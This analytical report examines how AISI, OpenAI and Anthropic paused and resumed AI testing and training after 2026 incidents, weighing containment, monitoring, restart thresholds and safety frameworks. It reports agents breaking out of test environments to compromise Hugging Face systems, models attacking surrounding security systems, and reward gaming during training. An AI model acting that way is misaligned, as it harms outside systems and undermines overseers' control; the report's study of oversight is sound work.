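In August, the Institute committed to three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that could flag or block actions as they happened, and a reassessment of how it designed its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, reports that the Institute had made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing.

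Publishing the conditions so far ahead made it harder to weaken them later. But they only describe work to be done, so AISI could satisfy "introduce real-time monitoring" with a monitor that missed half of all violations. A condition that required a specific result, such as "the monitor blocks at least 95 of 100 planted violations", would be harder to meet and easier for outsiders to check.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

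OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test and training run in which a model could use tools. In early July, it patched a problem in its testing and resumed, but the problem recurred within days. On 19 July, it detected a wider incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised systems at Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said it believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but the agents were being tested without them.

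Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately whether each remaining type of work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

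On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the incident, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI committed to slowing work on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had made such a commitment about its own model because of cyber risk.

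OpenAI worked out its requirements for resuming during the pause and published them on 18 August. Work that ran untrusted code needed stronger isolation, and a single breach must not be enough to open a path to the internet. Monitoring had to cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the meantime, smaller training runs would provide evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, only ten days after the requirements were published, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

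### Finding the cause

OpenAI's July patch did not prevent a recurrence, so it fixed at most part of the problem. An organisation that removes only the symptom may also make the next failure harder to notice.

The cause of misbehaviour can be hard to establish. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Correcting the instructions would have been simple, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5's motives on 23 October, three weeks after it announced the return to testing.

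Resuming before the behaviour is fully explained is defensible if the new safeguards contain it whatever the agent's motives are. For example, an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot contact strangers through it. The organisation then has to test the containment as thoroughly as it would have tested the explanation.

Anthropic suspected that models learn to take harmful shortcuts from faulty training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments with this flaw and put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated internal and outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not establish that this caused the July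 incidents. Anthropic's hypothesis is only that the incidents were at least partly related to rewarded cheating.

Developers who know when a fault began can also work out where to restart training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour. If Anthropic had fixed the environments but continued from the latest copy, the model might have kept the behaviour.

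### Testing the repaired assumption

AISI's figures give an idea of how many tests a repair needs. If a repair achieved nothing and 8% of runs still went wrong, the chance of 35 clean runs in a row would be about 5%, so that result is reasonable evidence that the repair did something. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes wrong, AISI would need about 3,000 clean runs that were independent of one another and resembled the work it planned to resume.

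OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and built tests to tempt models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra took unsanctioned actions like those in AISI's incident more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct, because each organisation's test resembled its own incident, and a model could improve on one test and get worse on the other. Using the last incident as the main test for resuming therefore has a serious weakness. A repaired system should also be tested in situations that nobody had in mind while repairing it, preferably designed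 by people who didn't work on the repair.

Anthropic found a similar gap: its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the incidents. It has added tests for those behaviours, including a faulty task with no permitted solution. These should help it recognise a repeat, but it acknowledges that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

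### Restarting in stages

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its more secure environments first and trained on a small scale before restarting the largest run. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by the end of August, while some high-risk environments stayed paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

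Resuming in stages limits the damage if a repair has failed. Suppose the coding company restarts its agent on 10% of its usual work. If the main monitor still catches only 40% of harmful actions, it will miss six a month instead of 60.

However, a small stage provides little evidence. The agent takes about ten harmful actions in that month, and the company sees only the ones it catches. If it catches four, it can't tell whether the monitor missed six or the agent took only four. The company should therefore plant as many test cases during the first stage as it would at full scale. It should also restore the agent's deletion permission last, since one deletion can do serious harm even when the agent has little work.

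### Why restarting should need more evidence than stopping

Suppose the coding company uses the same threshold to halt its agent and to restart it. In an earlier example, halting was worthwhile when the chance that the agent's reasoning had become uninformative was above about 27%. The company put that chance at 10% before running a test that detects 80% of such failures and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The test raised an alarm, which increased the chance to 64%, so the company halted the agent.

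The company now repeats the test and gets no alarm. The chance of failure falls to 27.2%, just under the exact threshold of 27.3%, so the company restarts the agent. If the next test raises an alarm, the chance jumps to 86% and the company halts the agent again. The agent could stop and start with every result even if its reasoning had not changed.

Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at, say, 19°C and off at 21°C. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*. The company could keep 27% as its threshold for halting but restart only when the chance of failure is below 5%. If the test results are independent, this takes three clean tests in a row.

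| Clean tests in a row after the alarm | Chance that the reasoning has failed | Chance that uninformative reasoning passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.8% |

A single threshold for pausing and resuming looks better because the calculation behind it omits the work interrupted by each halt and the staff time needed for each restart. Running another test is also safer while the agent is stopped, since a wrong result can do no harm until the company acts on it.

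The gap prolongs needless halts. If the reasoning was informative all along, the company still has to wait for three clean results, and there is a 14% chance of another false alarm in the first three tests. The wait is usually three days with daily tests and three months with monthly tests. A company that wants a demanding standard for restarting has to be able to test quickly, or managers will abandon the standard the first time they use it.

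OpenAI's 30-minute rule also requires much less evidence to stop work than to show that it is safe to resume. A single unexplained alert is enough to stop the work, although it is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### What the companies have promised

The large developers publish frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks differ a good deal on pausing.

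| Company and framework | What triggers the commitment | What the company has committed to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model reaches "Critical" capability | Pause development while it works out further safeguards |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Anthropic believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Delay development |
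| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Review a safety case before release, and in some cases before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's commitment to pause is the firmest of the three. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's "Critical" rating triggered it, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Anthropic once had a comparable commitment to stop training models it could not control, but Axios reports that it withdrew this in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe. Google DeepMind's framework focuses on whether a finished model is safe enough to use, and reaching a threshold does not automatically pause training.

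All three commitments depend mainly on what a model can do. The July failures were in containment and monitoring, which can fail even when a model has crossed no threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol was below "Critical", so its rating gave AISI no reason to stop its tests. A framework that also covered failed assumptions would list the safeguards each activity relies on and require a pause when one could no longer be confirmed. OpenAI has acknowledged that it needs to go beyond its present framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company plans to rewrite it.

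Even a firm commitment leaves room for judgement. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold. The restart is compatible with its framework, which requires a pause only until the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI itself decided how capable the model was, which safeguards it needed and whether they were working.

### What pausing costs

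OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. The figure varies widely between types of work and excludes idle time and the engineering needed to rebuild the research environments, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays". Part of the monitoring relies on the models' visible reasoning, which is becoming less informative, so the same amount of monitoring may provide less protection in future.

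Anthropic paused most new product features during its spring security work and lost several weeks of its higher-risk reinforcement learning in the summer. Neither company has said what its delays cost, so outsiders can't weigh that cost against the harm the pauses might have prevented.

If testing pauses while development continues, outside knowledge of models' dangers falls behind. While AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were suspended, developers went on building models, and OpenAI prepared to release the first model it had rated "Critical". Where testing and development share scarce secure computers or staff, there is a good case for resuming the tests first.

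### Who judges whether a pause was enough

A narrow pause is better than a broad one if it covers everything in doubt, so the criticism that OpenAI paused very little does not by itself show a fault. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that the company did not freeze development. OpenAI paused a particular set of high-risk training and tests, while product work, most releases and most research continued. Its doubts concerned capable models that could run code or reach outside systems, and it did stop that kind of work.

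The complaint that OpenAI judged its own pause is stronger. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies called in July for more details of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with external advisers, which its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing. It promised a technical report but gave no date. OpenAI based its decision to restart largely on requirements it had written and tests it had run. AISI's later findings about Astra show why independent assessment matters.

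Outside investigators depend on the cooperation of the organisations they investigate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several oversight practices, but that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements. Both AISI and Anthropic planned independent reviews by METR. When AISI announced its review, it and METR were still working out what the review would cover.

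The kind of evidence matters as much as access to it. The congressional letter to Anthropic complains that the company had not properly answered a question about evidence other than transcripts. Transcripts include the agent's own reasoning, so an investigator who sees nothing else has to assume that this reasoning is informative. That may be the assumption under investigation. Network records and direct examination of the model's internal activity would provide a partly independent check.

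OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are willing to slow down. OpenAI wrote in September that responsible development requires "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from an industry-wide arrangement. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated slowing as soon as possible.

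The summer's pauses lasted weeks, and both companies were still among the leading developers afterwards. Anthropic's February argument against pausing alone is therefore a poor reason to avoid short pauses. It has some merit for longer ones, because a developer that stopped for a year could lose its influence over how others behave, and pauses of a few weeks are weak evidence about the effects of a much longer one.

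Delaying a release does not remove the risk inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The summer's incidents all happened during tests, not in ordinary public use. A company that cancels a release but keeps giving the same model difficult tasks and powerful tools is continuing the activity that went wrong.
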